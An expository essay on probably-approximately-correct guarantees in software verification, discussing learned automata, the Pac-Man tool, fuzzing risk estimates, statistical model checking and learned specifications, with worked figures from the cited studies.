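In a timed automaton, the next state can depend on how long the machine has waited. In *PAC Learning of Deterministic One-Clock Timed Automata*, Shen, An and colleagues learned a model of the TCP protocol with 11 states and 10 actions. The learner also received information about when the clock was reset. They set ε = δ = 0.001 and ran the learner 30 times. Each run used between about 108,000 and 144,000 random tests, and 28 of the 30 models were exactly correct. The other two passed at least 99.99 per cent of 20,000 further tests.

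That is much better than the guarantee requires, but it is not typical. On six randomly generated automata, with ten runs each, the learner got 26 of 60 models exactly right at ε = δ = 0.001 and only 3 of 60 at ε = δ = 0.01.

The choice of D strongly affected the learned models. Shen and colleagues made half of their tests valid sequences for the system, and the other half valid sequences with one step changed at random. When they drew actions and delays uniformly instead, nearly all the tests were invalid sequences that exercised little of the protocol, and some of the TCP models learned this way lacked transitions back to the initial state. Those models had the same ε and δ guarantee, which was valid under the uniform distribution. However, the better distribution came from a random walk through the target system, which a tester cannot do with a real black box. For that case, Shen and colleagues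 suggest recording users' inputs and varying them slightly.

The quality of the counterexamples also affects the number of tests, because poor ones lead to extra rounds and each extra round makes the next round longer. Without a step that shortened and simplified each counterexample, equivalence queries on some of the random automata rose by around 150 per cent and tests by around 400 per cent.

### Mealy machines

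A Mealy machine is an automaton that produces an output with every input. Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines*, ask what share of all input sequences of length n leave such a machine in a safe state. They learn a formula that describes the safe sequences, using an algorithm from Valiant's 1984 paper, and assume that the system answers every query correctly. For a confidence of 1 − 1/h, the method needs

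$$L \ge 2h\,(x + \ln h)$$

random safe sequences to start from, where x is the number of safe sequences of length n. Unlike Angluin's rule, this bound grows with the system, and x can grow exponentially with n.

The test case is a car with three steering inputs and a lane-keeping system, with L = 1,000 throughout. Confidence is 95 per cent at three steps, 58 per cent at five and about zero at ten. At ten steps the method also badly underestimates the safe share, putting it at 2 per cent when 1,000 plain random runs put it at 87 per cent. If the plain estimate is about right, 95 per cent confidence at ten steps would take about two million samples, although only 59,049 sequences of that length exist. The three-step and five-step cases didn't need sampling, because they have only 27 and 243 possible sequences, and trying each one once would have given the exact answer in fewer than 1,000 runs.

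## How does a sampled guarantee work on real programs?

Chen and colleagues built Pac-Man to apply Angluin's sampling rule to C programs. They released the method in 2015 and presented it at a software engineering conference in 2016. Pac-Man needs the program's source code, so the program is not a black box. The learned automaton represents the set of paths that real runs can take through the code. The tool reports either a real bug or a sampled guarantee about the program.

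### Programs as strings of decisions

Suppose the vendor of the file server publishes the code, and the fault turns out to be six nested tests. The program checks whether the first input is a logout. It checks whether the second is also a logout only if the first was, and so on through the sequence OORORR. When all six match, an assertion fails, which means that a condition the programmer expected to hold does not. If we write 1 for each "if" branch and 0 for each "else", the 729 possible sequences of six inputs produce only seven decision strings: 0, 10, 110, 1110, 11110, 111110 and 111111. Only 111111 is an error.

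Decision strings distinguish runs that the usual measures of test coverage treat as the same. A test suite can execute every line and branch of a loop by going through it only once or twice, but each number of passes gives a different string.

A string is feasible if some input produces it. If a program tests x > 0 twice without changing x in between, 11 and 00 are feasible but 10 and 01 are not.

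A finite automaton can't always describe the feasible strings exactly. For example, a program might read a number n, run one loop n times and then another n times, and assert that the two counts agree. Each feasible string has n 1s and a 0 for the first loop, the same for the second, and a final 0 because the assertion doesn't fail. An automaton would have to store n to recognise exactly these strings, but n can be larger than its number of states. Exact learning would therefore never finish on this program, whereas a sampled guarantee requires only an automaton that rarely disagrees with the samples.

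### The loop

Pac-Man uses two automata, C and B. C is learned and approximates the set of feasible strings. B accepts every string that leads to an error in the program's control-flow graph, a diagram with a node for each step and arrows to the possible next steps. B is easy to build because its states are the nodes of the graph, and once it reaches an error it accepts whatever follows. B ignores the values of variables, so many of the strings it accepts may be infeasible. The program is correct if B accepts no feasible string.

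Recursive functions make B harder to build. The program must return to the right place after each call, and a finite automaton cannot store an unlimited number of return points. If it could jump back to any return point, it would accept many errors that the program cannot make. For such programs, Chen and colleagues give B a stack to store the return points. C remains an ordinary finite automaton, and an algorithm can still determine whether B and C overlap.

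The procedure resembles black-box checking, with B as the specification and random samples in place of the W-method:

1. The learner builds C from membership queries, each of which asks whether one string is feasible. Pac-Man reconstructs the path from the string and passes it to CPAchecker, a model checker for C programs, which works out whether any input follows that path. A constraint solver could do the same with a formula that combines all the conditions along the path.
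2. Pac-Man looks for a string that both C and B accept. If there is one and it is feasible, it is a real bug and the procedure stops. If it is infeasible, C should not have accepted it, and it goes back to the learner as a counterexample.
3. If C and B have no string in common, Pac-Man samples runs of the program. When the string of a run is missing from C, the run is either an error, which Pac-Man reports, or a counterexample for the learner.
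4. If C accepts every sample that Angluin's rule calls for, Pac-Man returns C and declares the program probably approximately correct.

On the server's faulty code, the learner might have received only the strings 0, 10 and 110 and built an automaton that accepts any number of 1s, with or without a 0 at the end. That automaton overlaps with B at 111111. CPAchecker then finds that the inputs OORORR produce this string, although no test has used these inputs or similar ones.

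The loop may run forever. Chen and colleagues prove that it finishes when some finite automaton describes the feasible strings exactly.

### What counts as a random run?

A run can be sampled by choosing every input uniformly at random. Each decision string then comes up in proportion to the number of inputs that produce it, so some almost never do. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that takes two random 64-bit integers, x and y, and tests whether both are zero. The chance of taking the "if" branch is 2^−128, so at a billion runs a second the expected wait is about 10^22 years. If that branch contains an error, the program passes at any ε that is practical to test. The guarantee is true, because the error is that improbable under uniform inputs, but a user who leaves two fields at zero will trigger the error.

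Pac-Man therefore takes its samples from Crest, a concolic (concrete and symbolic) tester. Crest runs the program on a random input and records the decisions made in that run. It then picks one decision to flip, keeps the decisions before it, and uses a solver to find an input that follows the new path. Crest can then reach the branch where x and y are both zero by flipping one or two decisions.

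On the server's nested tests, if a tester always flips the last decision, each run adds at least one 1, so the tester gets from 0 to 111111 in at most seven runs and every batch of ten runs contains the fault. Ten runs on uniformly random inputs contain it only about 1.4 per cent of the time.

Pac-Man counts each batch of k runs as one draw and restarts Crest after it, which keeps the draws independent. If S is a batch and D_k the resulting distribution over batches, the claim about C becomes

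$$\Pr_{S\sim D_k}[\text{some run in } S \text{ is missing from } C] \le \varepsilon,\ \text{with confidence } 1-\delta.$$

At ε = δ = 0.1, Angluin's rule requires 30 tests for the first automaton. Each test becomes a batch, so with ten runs per batch the total is 300.

This claim is at least as strong as the corresponding one about uniform inputs. Every batch starts with a random input, so if more than a fraction ε of such inputs produced strings missing from C, more than a fraction ε of batches would contain one too. How much stronger the claim is depends on the solver. If a branch runs only when a cryptographic hash of the input equals a certain number, the solver is unlikely to find such an input, and the tester will not reach the branch. Someone could hide a backdoor this way. Neither distribution describes how people will use the program.

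### Missing paths and surplus paths

C can be wrong because it lacks feasible strings or because it accepts infeasible ones. Every sampled string comes from a real run of the program and is therefore feasible, so a sample can only reveal a string that C lacks. For the program with two loops, an automaton that accepts any number of 1s in the first block and any number in the second would pass every sample, even though it would be wrong about infinitely many strings. Chen and colleagues' formal definition of error covers both kinds of mistake, but when all samples are feasible, the infeasible strings that C accepts add nothing to the measured error.

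This hardly matters for safety. Once C and B share no strings, every real error is a feasible string missing from C, which sampling can expose. A batch therefore contains an error with probability at most ε, again with confidence 1 − δ.

A surplus string cannot cause a real error to be missed. At worst, it lies in B and raises an alarm that CPAchecker takes some time to dismiss. The surplus strings of the two-loop program raise no alarms, because they all end with the assertion holding.

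The surplus limits what else C can be used for. If C contains no path to an error, that is evidence that the program has none, but a path in C on which the server finally closes a file is not evidence that the program can ever close it, because the path may be one that no run can take.

### The experiment

Chen and colleagues tried Pac-Man on 24 programs with recursive functions from the 2015 Competition on Software Verification, where research groups compare their verifiers on a common set of tasks. The programs include the Ackermann function and Euclid's algorithm, and eight of the 24 contain an error. The researchers set ε = δ = 0.1, used batches of ten and allowed 900 seconds per program, the same as the competition. They repeated everything three times with each of five learning algorithms, which gave these averages:

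| Learner | Correct programs passed | Bugs found | Faulty programs passed | False alarms | Timeouts | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV | 15 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2,406 s |
| L* | 9.67 | 6.33 | 1.67 | 0 | 6.33 | 6,668 s |
| L*, column variant | 10 | 6 | 1.33 | 1 | 5.67 | 6,565 s |
| RS | 11.33 | 6.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 4.33 | 5,786 s |
| NL* | 8.33 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7.67 | 7,972 s |

KV, an algorithm by Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, did best because it stores the answers to its queries in a tree instead of a table, which leaves fewer gaps to fill. It made 2,896 membership queries, against 8,898 for L*. It also made 548 equivalence queries, seven times as many as L*, but the reduction in membership queries mattered more because they were the bottleneck. They took up 30 per cent of the running time with KV and at least 58 per cent with every other learner.

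The false alarms are odd, since the method reports an error only after confirming that the path is feasible. Chen and colleagues do not explain these alarms, which presumably come from one of the tools that Pac-Man combines rather than from the method itself.

Four of the six bugs that Pac-Man found with KV came from the overlap between C and B, and the other two came from Crest's samples. Chen and colleagues also ran Crest with a second search strategy that targets unexplored branches more aggressively. The numbers of passes, bugs and misses stayed the same, and the total time fell by about a sixth.

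Pac-Man solved 21 of 24 programs, more than any entrant in that year's recursive category except the winner. Chen and colleagues compare the tools by counting correct verdicts, which slightly favors Pac-Man. The count leaves out the two faulty programs that Pac-Man passed, and a pass from Pac-Man is a weaker claim than a proof.

To test the learned automata, the researchers generated 100 fresh batches for each of the 15 that KV had produced for correct programs. The automata accepted 1,487 of the 1,500 batches, or 99.13 per cent, compared with the guaranteed 90 per cent. But the guarantee applies to each automaton separately, and the pooled figure doesn't show whether every one met it. If all 13 rejected batches belonged to the same program, its automaton accepted only 87 out of 100. With δ = 0.1, it would not be surprising if one or two of the 15 automata fell below 90 per cent.

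The automata also performed well in a test that the guarantee does not cover. Those learned with one search strategy accepted 99.27 per cent of the batches that the other strategy generated, and those learned with the other accepted 98.2 per cent of the first strategy's batches.

### The two faulty programs that passed

With KV, Pac-Man passed 17 programs, of which two (12 per cent) were faulty. The 10 per cent failure probability probably doesn't explain this, although the two figures are close.

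Chen and colleagues explain what a pass means in a corollary to their main theorem. Suppose Pac-Man passes a program, and someone then runs the same concolic tester on it with the same search strategy and batch size. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that the tester finds an error in this next batch is below ε. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover errors that this tester cannot reach.

In a separate trial, Chen and colleagues checked that restarting Crest every ten runs does no harm by running it alone on the eight faulty programs, with and without restarts. Either way it found the bug in the same six programs, and with restarts it never needed more than four batches. On the other two, Addition03 and Fibonacci05, it ran out of time. The paper doesn't name the two faulty programs that Pac-Man passed, but these are the obvious candidates. At the average speed of 0.75 seconds a batch,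 Crest would have run about 1,200 batches on each without finding the error. The chance that one more batch would find it is then almost certainly far below 10 per cent. If so, the corollary's prediction was right for both programs even though both contain a bug.

A smaller ε would not have helped much. At ε = 0.01, Pac-Man would have needed about 300 batches for its first automaton, and Crest would most likely have found no error in those either. Luck or a different learner could help. The averages for L* and RS imply that each found seven bugs in at least one of its three runs, so at least one of the two errors could be found.

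A pass is easily mistaken for a stronger guarantee than the corollary gives. Plambeck and colleagues, who discuss Pac-Man as related work, describe it as determining "with PAC confidence that there exist no feasible error path", but two of the 17 programs that passed had a feasible error path.

The corollary is more useful to someone who is already testing with Crest and wants to know when to stop. In the 2016 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues suggest that a team could stop once the bound on the next batch's chance of finding a bug falls below the level at which more testing is worth the money. The bound ignores errors the tester can't reach, but this doesn't affect the decision because further batches wouldn't find those errors.

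### Similar loops since 2015

Pac-Man is not among the tools listed in the SV-COMP (2026) results. The competition's recursive category has grown from 24 programs to 174, of which 70 are faulty. The best score in the category was 151 points out of a possible 278. Scores can't be read as the number of programs solved, because a wrong verdict loses far more points than a right one gains, and one tool finished on −1,441.

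Verifiers in the competition are now also expected to back up their verdicts with evidence, in files called witnesses. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that separate checking tools analysed 229,118 witnesses for C programs. Pac-Man has a path that others can check when it finds a bug, but when it passes a program, it has only the learned model C and a record of samples, which nobody can use to confirm that the program is correct.

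Researchers have since used similar loops on neural networks. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) combines L*, model checking and random sampling. A cycle in one of its intermediate automata can yield a family of inputs that the network gets wrong, which is better evidence of a systematic problem than a single bad input.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, study networks that classify sequences of numbers, such as share prices. They want to know whether a network is robust, meaning that a small change to an input does not flip its classification. They replace the network with a register automaton, which is a finite automaton that can also store a few numbers and compare later ones with them. An algorithm can decide exactly whether the automaton is robust, even when the change may alter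 the length of the sequence. If the algorithm finds a small change that flips the automaton's classification, the researchers try the same change on the network. If the network's classification also flips, they have found a real failure of robustness; otherwise, they return the example to the learner.

They ran this loop 190 times, on 19 classification tasks with two kinds of network and five ways of measuring a change. The loop found a real failure in 142 runs, accepted an automaton in 38 and was inconclusive in 10. It also discarded 1,837 changes that flipped the automaton's output but not the network's.

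The 142 failures are certain because the network itself made them. The 38 acceptances are weaker evidence about the network than a pass from Pac-Man is about a program. Hong and colleagues note that their guarantee concerns the automaton, and that the network may still change its answer on some nearby sequence where the automaton doesn't. Pac-Man's conclusion carries over to the program because the property it checks concerns the runs it samples. Robustness instead concerns the neighbours of the samples, and the procedure compares the automaton with the network only on the samples and the few neighbours its algorithm selects.

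Repeated rounds also weaken the guarantee. Each round draws 600 fresh samples and has a failure probability of 0.05 for the comparison with the network alone. The loop can run for ten rounds, and the experiments keep that probability fixed, whereas Angluin's rule lowers it each round. By Hong and colleagues' formula, the guaranteed confidence over ten rounds is at most 50 per cent. They point out that dividing the failure probability among the rounds would fix this. Here, that would take about 460 more samples per round.

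### When to stop testing

Fuzzing researchers now study the question behind the corollary, which is what the same tester would still find. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. *STADS* (2018) treats each new path through the program like a newly discovered species, and estimates the probability U that the next input reveals a new path. If every vulnerability shows up as a new path, the probability that the next input exposes a new vulnerability is at most U. In one campaign, U was about 2 × 10^−8 after 100 hours, so finding the next new path would take about 50 million more inputs on average.

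These estimates have the same limit as the corollary. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of an Android app with a vulnerability that only a system event, such as a low battery, exposes. If the fuzzer cannot generate system events, its estimate of the remaining risk leaves out this vulnerability, no matter how long the fuzzer runs.

The estimates are also less reliable for fuzzers that use earlier results to choose new inputs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier work that found existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. A tester who relies on such an estimate may therefore stop too early.

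*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) deals with fuzzers that look for differences in behaviour instead of crashes. It uses the statistics of rare extremes to estimate how likely a longer campaign is to find a larger difference than any seen so far. *Raise or Check?* (2026) uses past data to predict which days' code changes deserve additional fuzzing. Its data cover 15 C and C++ projects and 968 vulnerability reports, and in simulations its most efficient strategy needed about 92 fuzzing sessions per vulnerability found. Predictions like these help a team allocate its testing effort, but they do not bound the error of any particular program.

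The sampling arithmetic is most reliable when the tester knows the distribution. *ProbTest* (2025) applies it to programs that make random choices, such as a skip list, a data structure that uses coin flips to arrange its contents. The tester can use the odds of the coin flips to calculate the probability of the least likely arrangement, and then how many times to repeat a test to have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a bug in that arrangement. When the researchers planted bugs and repeated the experiment 1,000 times, ProbTest found each bug at least 95.5 per cent of the time. This calculation is not possible for Crest, because nobody knows beforehand how likely it is to reach a given branch.

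## Does the learned model add anything to sampling the program itself?

A tester can get a sampled guarantee about a program without learning a model, by running Crest, the tool that supplies Pac-Man's samples, and applying the zero-failure bound to the batches. For ε = δ = 0.1, 22 batches without an error are enough, because 0.9^22 is about 0.098. The tester can then claim, with 90 per cent confidence, that the next batch has at most a 10 per cent chance of containing an error. A pass from Pac-Man supports the same claim.

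Pac-Man needs at least 30 batches for this guarantee and must also learn an automaton. Without a model, 22 batches are enough, and they take about 17 seconds at Crest's average speed, whereas Pac-Man averaged 100 seconds per program with its fastest learner. The automaton doesn't improve the bound, since 30 clean batches without a model would lower ε to 7.4 per cent. If learning the model is worth the extra time, the reason must be something other than this guarantee.

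### Errors that the samples missed

A learned automaton generalises from the program runs it was learned from, so it may contain a path to an error that no test has taken. Four of the six bugs that Pac-Man found with the KV learner came from such paths. But sampling would probably have found them too, since Crest alone also found six bugs in the same programs. With two of the other learners, Pac-Man found a seventh bug in some runs. This is weak evidence that the model can find bugs that sampling misses, though a lucky sample could also explain it.

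Black-box checking provides better evidence, because in Pellen and colleagues' comparison it found bugs that tests generated directly from the specification missed.

Searching the model is useful for finding more bugs, but if the search finds none, ε and δ do not change, so the guarantee is no stronger. The program may be correct, or the learner may never have encountered the start of the path that leads to the error. For example, the two-state model of the file server obeys the access rule even though the server still has its fault.

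### Many properties at once

Suppose the server's owner wants to check a thousand rules instead of one. If the learned model C has passed its tests and contains no run that breaks any of the rules, then any run that does break one must be missing from C. The probability that a batch breaks at least one rule is therefore at most ε, with no correction for the number of rules.

Sampling can do the same if the tester has the whole list of rules beforehand. The tester counts a batch as failed if it breaks any rule, so 22 clean batches bound the probability that a batch breaks at least one. *MCPA* (Böhme, 2019) gives an algorithm that checks a list of properties on every run in this way, so the number of runs does not depend on the length of the list.

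The model has an advantage when someone thinks of a rule after seeing the runs. For example, the rule "only the sequences recorded so far ever occur" fits every recorded run, but the next run will probably break it. A tester without a model must either collect fresh runs for each new rule or allow in advance for every rule that might be chosen. Allowing for 1,000 candidate rules takes 88 batches instead of 22. A tester with a model needs no such allowance, because the learner fixes C before drawing the final tests. For any rule chosen later, a model checker can determine whether C contains a violation. If C contains none, the original bound applies.

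To provide this, C has to pass a harder test than the program does. It must contain nearly every path that the samples take, including the harmless ones. A program with many different harmless paths can pass 22 batches easily while the learner runs out of time, as L* did on about a quarter of Chen and colleagues' programs. If C also contains surplus paths that break the new rule, the learner has to correct C and test it again on fresh batches.

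### Sampling programs in use

Böhme calls the direct approach Monte Carlo program analysis. The tester runs the program many times, records whether a property held in each run, and calculates an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Every run must end, and any violation must be visible. The runs must be independent and come from the same distribution as the runs the claim is about. Under these conditions, the method works on any program the tester can run, in any language and without the source code. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a violation is at most ε = 10^−5 takes about 300,000 runs with none.

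The runs can come from real users, which avoids much of the difficulty of choosing a test distribution. Netflix handled 86.4 billion requests a day in 2018. If none of a day's requests exposed a security flaw, we could be 99 per cent confident that the probability of a request exposing one was below 5.3 × 10^−11. However, a flaw counts only if the monitoring recognises it, and attackers do not send ordinary requests. L* could not rely on runs from real users alone, because its membership queries require particular inputs.

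Estimating how often a property fails costs far more than confirming that it almost never does. To get within ε of the true probability, whatever it is, Hoeffding's inequality asks for

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

runs. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 that is 2.6 million, against 4,603 if no run fails. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the first number by a hundred and the second only by ten. Checking many properties is no longer free either. Each estimate has its own chance δ of being off by more than ε, so out of a thousand estimates at 99 per cent confidence, up to ten may be wrong on average.

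Böhme compared this kind of estimate with probabilistic symbolic execution, which works out the condition for each path through the code and counts the inputs that satisfy it. On a program that manages a binomial heap, 3.8 million random runs took half a second and the counting tool took 57 seconds. On a binary tree, sampling took about 5 seconds and the counting tool about 7 minutes. The estimates were usually within 0.0005 of the true values. But the counting tool calculates probabilities exactly, and the comparison covers only two small programs. Program size is a more serious limitation for probabilistic symbolic execution than speed, since Böhme found no reports of experiments with it on programs longer than a few hundred lines.

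### The risk left after fuzzing

*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

The species approach of *STADS* offers them a number. If f₁ is the number of behaviours that have turned up exactly once in n inputs, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next input reveals a new behaviour is

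$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose a million inputs produced 20 paths that occurred once and 10 that occurred twice. The estimate is then 20 in a million. A related formula, which also uses the paths seen twice, predicts that another million inputs would reduce the estimate to about 7 in a million.

The zero-failure bound gives a better limit than the species estimate on the chance that the next input exposes an error. After a million independent inputs with no errors, it puts that chance below 3 in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. The species estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue fuzzing, because it measures how much the fuzzer is still discovering.

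Some engineers reject any such extrapolation. John Rushby argued in 1992 that tests at a few critical points can support conclusions about a whole bridge because physical behaviour is continuous, whereas software can behave very differently on neighbouring inputs. Böhme replies that newer statistical methods do not assume continuity. This answers Rushby's objection for frequencies, because the estimate is about the next input from the same source, but it does not answer his point about any particular untested input.

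A more practical difficulty is that many fuzzers adapt. AFL, a widely used one, keeps the inputs that reach new paths and alters them to produce later inputs. The inputs are then not independent, and the chance of a discovery changes during the campaign. One discovery can open up a part of the program that earlier inputs had almost no chance of reaching, and any estimate made before it will have been too low. Restarting after every batch, as Pac-Man does with Crest, would restore independence, but a fuzzer that needs days to reach the deeper parts of a program would never reach them.

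In the experiments for *STADS*, which fuzzed six programs with AFL for a total of 8.2 months, the estimates had a reasonably low bias that shrank as the campaigns went on. But researchers later found that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk for adaptive fuzzers. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) examines estimates of the most code a fuzzer could ever reach, which teams use to set budgets and decide when to stop.

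### Statistical model checking

Some systems make random choices themselves, as when a protocol waits for a random time before resending a message. The usual question about them is whether a property holds with at least some probability θ. Statistical model checking answers it by running the system many times. The method only requires that the system can be run, so it can handle many systems that are too large for exact calculation (Legay and Delahaye, 2010, *Statistical Model Checking*).

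A common procedure is Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The tester picks one value slightly above θ and one slightly below. After each run, the test compares how probable the outcomes so far would be under each value, and it stops once they are sufficiently more probable under one than the other. It finishes quickly when the true probability is far from θ. If the true probability lies between the two values, either answer is acceptable. The method does not work if something other than chance, such as a scheduler or an attacker, makes some of the choices, because those choices have no known distribution to sample from.

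Many tools instead estimate the probability and report an interval around the estimate. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true value in at least 95 per cent of repetitions, whatever that value is. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveys the default methods in current tools. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of eight tools use a method that provably meets this requirement, but only two of ten do when the user fixes the width of the interval.

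The file server's fault appears in one of 729 random sequences of six inputs. The width of the textbook Wald interval depends on the observed share of failures. In about two thirds of all samples of 300 runs, the fault does not appear, so the observed share and the width are both zero. The tool would then report a failure probability of exactly zero with "95 per cent confidence", although Wald intervals for this fault and sample size contain the true value only about a third of the time. For the same data, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Budde and colleagues recommend, would extend from zero to 1.2 per cent.

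Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough, as one algorithm in *MCPA* does, causes a related problem. Intervals are narrowest when the observed share is close to zero or one, so the procedure tends to stop just when chance has pushed the estimate towards an extreme. *MCPA* tests the interval's reliability only for a fixed number of runs, so its experiments do not show that the algorithm achieves its stated confidence. The bound from 300,000 clean runs is unaffected, because the number of runs is fixed beforehand.

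How much this matters depends on the system. Budde and colleagues also tested intervals for average totals, such as costs, on 44 benchmark cases. Textbook intervals with a nominal 95 per cent confidence level contained the true value 94.6 per cent of the time on average and 90.8 per cent in the worst case. With early stopping, the average fell to 93.7 per cent and the worst case to 72.3 per cent.

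### Learning and sampling in equal time

In *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) gave learning and direct sampling the same computing time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. The learned models were Markov chains, which have a probability on each transition. The learning algorithms arrange recorded runs in a tree and merge points that end in the same observation and seem to have similar futures. A model checker then calculates the probability of the property from the merged model. Direct sampling estimates this probability as the share of runs that satisfy the property. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on standard benchmark protocols and randomly generated chains, whose true probabilities they could calculate.

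Sampling the program directly was significantly more accurate than learning a model. Learning worked well for systems with few states, such as an eight-state random chain, but its results could be far off for larger ones. Some of its answers kept fluctuating as the data grew, so a user would not know which to trust. In a leader election protocol, the true probability of success within a given number of rounds rises in jumps. The learned model smoothed out the jumps and was badly wrong for three, four and five rounds, while direct sampling agreed with the true values.

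A model learned from a set of runs adds nothing to them except the assumption that merged states behave alike. If that assumption is right, the learner can join the beginning of one run to the end of another and so estimate combinations that no run contained, but if it is wrong, the model has an error that the raw runs did not have. Merging did not help with rare events in one data-link protocol, where runs that satisfied the property were so unlikely that the learned models assigned them probability zero. Direct sampling is no better at such properties.

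In two cases, Wang and colleagues could not sample the system directly because they could not restart it often enough. For simulated gene networks, the learned long-run probabilities were close to the true ones. For a water treatment plant, the models of three sensors gave each reading from another day an average probability of at least 0.97. But the readings change slowly, which makes the next one easy to predict, so success at this task is weak evidence about rare failures.

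Learning also needs more memory. Budde and colleagues note that plain statistical model checking uses a constant amount, while methods that learn a system's transition probabilities need memory that grows with the square of the number of states. Unlike plain sampling, however, these methods are also used for Markov decision processes, in which something other than chance chooses between actions.

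### A model that people can read

The remaining argument for a learned model is that people can read and reuse it. An engineer can check a small automaton for unexpected behavior, as was done for the TLS implementations, or turn it into a monitor for the running system. With a learned Markov chain, engineers can also ask questions with no time limit, such as whether a tank will ever run dry, which are hard to settle from finite runs. A model with ten thousand states is much harder to use in this way.

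*Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) presents LAR, a method intended to keep the learned model small. One example is Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it among users. The requirement limits the probability that eavesdroppers observe the real sender more than once. LAR first reduces each log entry from dozens of variables to one yes-or-no fact, whether eavesdroppers have already observed the sender more than once. It then learns a Markov chain from the reduced logs, and a model checker checks whether the chain meets the limit.

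The first chain is so coarse that it exceeds the limit. LAR then runs the real protocol and uses Wald's test to check whether the offending paths occur that often. If they did, it would report a violation. They don't, so LAR finds the transition whose probability the chain overestimates most and trains a classifier to separate the situations in which the protocol takes that transition from those in which it doesn't. The classifier supplies a second yes-or-no fact, in effect whether any rounds of the protocol remain, and the next chain stays within the limit. That chain has six states, while the largest version of the protocol has about two million.

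LAR verified every test system, while two older learning methods failed on about half of them. This test was easier than it sounds because the researchers always set the limit above the true probability, by 20 per cent in the main experiment, so "verified" was always the right answer. The accuracy of the models is more informative, and it varied. For one version of Crowds, the learned probability was 0.155 and the true probability was 0.146. For one circuit, the learned probability was 0.146 and the true probability was 0.270, so the model satisfies a limit of 0.2 that the real circuit exceeds.

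LAR's two verdicts also have different guarantees. When LAR reports a violation, the probability that the report is wrong is bounded, because LAR has sampled the real system. A "verified" verdict holds only if the learned model is correct, which the theory guarantees only for an unlimited number of logs. LAR's only numerical guarantee therefore comes from direct sampling. Wang and colleagues thought that checking the property by direct sampling might expose real violations faster. They could not predict which approach would confirm more quickly that a failure is rare enough, and left that comparison to future work.

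## What happens when the requirement itself is learned?

When nobody has written down what a program should do, a learner can infer the requirement from examples, or a language model can write it from a plain-language description. A verifier can then prove that the program meets this learned requirement. The proof is exact, but only for that requirement. How much it shows about the requirement people had in mind depends on where the two differ.

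### How the error carries over

Let T be the set of runs that people would accept and H the set that the learned requirement accepts. Draw a run w of the program at random. If w is outside T, it is either outside H as well or inside H, so

$$\Pr[w\notin T]\;\le\;\Pr[w\notin H]\;+\;\Pr[w\in H \text{ and } w\notin T].$$

The first term on the right is the probability that the program breaks the learned requirement, and a proof makes it zero. The second is the probability that the learned requirement accepts a run that the true one rejects. If the second term is at most ε, a program proved to meet the learned requirement violates the true one with probability at most ε. An exact proof against a requirement that is correct only to within ε therefore yields a sampled guarantee. If the program has only a sampled guarantee against H, the two values of ε add, as do the two values of δ.

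In the file server example, the four labelled runs left two possible rules. Suppose the learner picks the weaker one, "no read before the first login", and the vendor ships a server that ignores logouts and grants every read after the first login. A verifier can prove that this server obeys the learned rule. Yet 183 of the 729 sequences of six inputs, or 25 per cent, make it grant a read after a logout with no new login.

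A mistake in the other direction is not dangerous. If the learned rule were "at most one read per login", the verifier would reject a correct server, and an engineer would waste time on a false alarm. The inequality does not include such mistakes.

The bound ε must hold for runs of the program under test. Suppose someone checks the weaker rule against thousands of logs from an older server that worked correctly. A correct server never grants a read between a logout and the next login, so the two rules agree on every log and the measured error is zero. On the new server's runs, the error is 25 per cent. Labelling ten random runs of the new server would expose the problem with 94 per cent probability.

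Once the program provably satisfies H, its chance of violating T is exactly the second term, which a person can bound by labelling the program's own runs. The same labels would bound that chance without a learned requirement or a proof. By the zero-failure bound, 300 approved runs are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Learning the requirement therefore helps mainly when the learned requirement is exactly right, because the proof then covers every run, which no number of labels can do.

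### Learning a rule from labelled runs

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) addresses this case. Its learner searches for a formula in a temporal logic for finite runs, with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The user only has to label runs as acceptable or not, without reading or writing formulas.

The learner starts with ten labelled runs and lists every formula up to some size that fits them all. It takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis, picks another formula from the list, and searches for a run on which the two disagree. For the server's two rules, "login, logout, read" is such a run. The user labels the run, and the learner deletes every formula that conflicts with the label, which always includes one of the two.

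To find a run that separates two formulas, the learner tries runs in order of length and tracks what each formula still requires of the rest of the run. Only finitely many combinations of these requirements exist, so the search must end. If it finds no such run, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking the user.

Roy and Huang prove that the learned formula is exactly right under two main conditions. The formula the user has in mind must be among the candidates searched, and the learner must keep comparing its hypothesis with other candidates until it can't distinguish the hypothesis from any that remain. If the labels are correct, each one then removes at least one wrong candidate and never the right one.

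If either condition fails, only a final check on fresh runs is left. The learner fixes its hypothesis and draws new runs from a chosen distribution, and the user labels them. If all the labels agree with the hypothesis, the zero-failure bound limits its error under that distribution.

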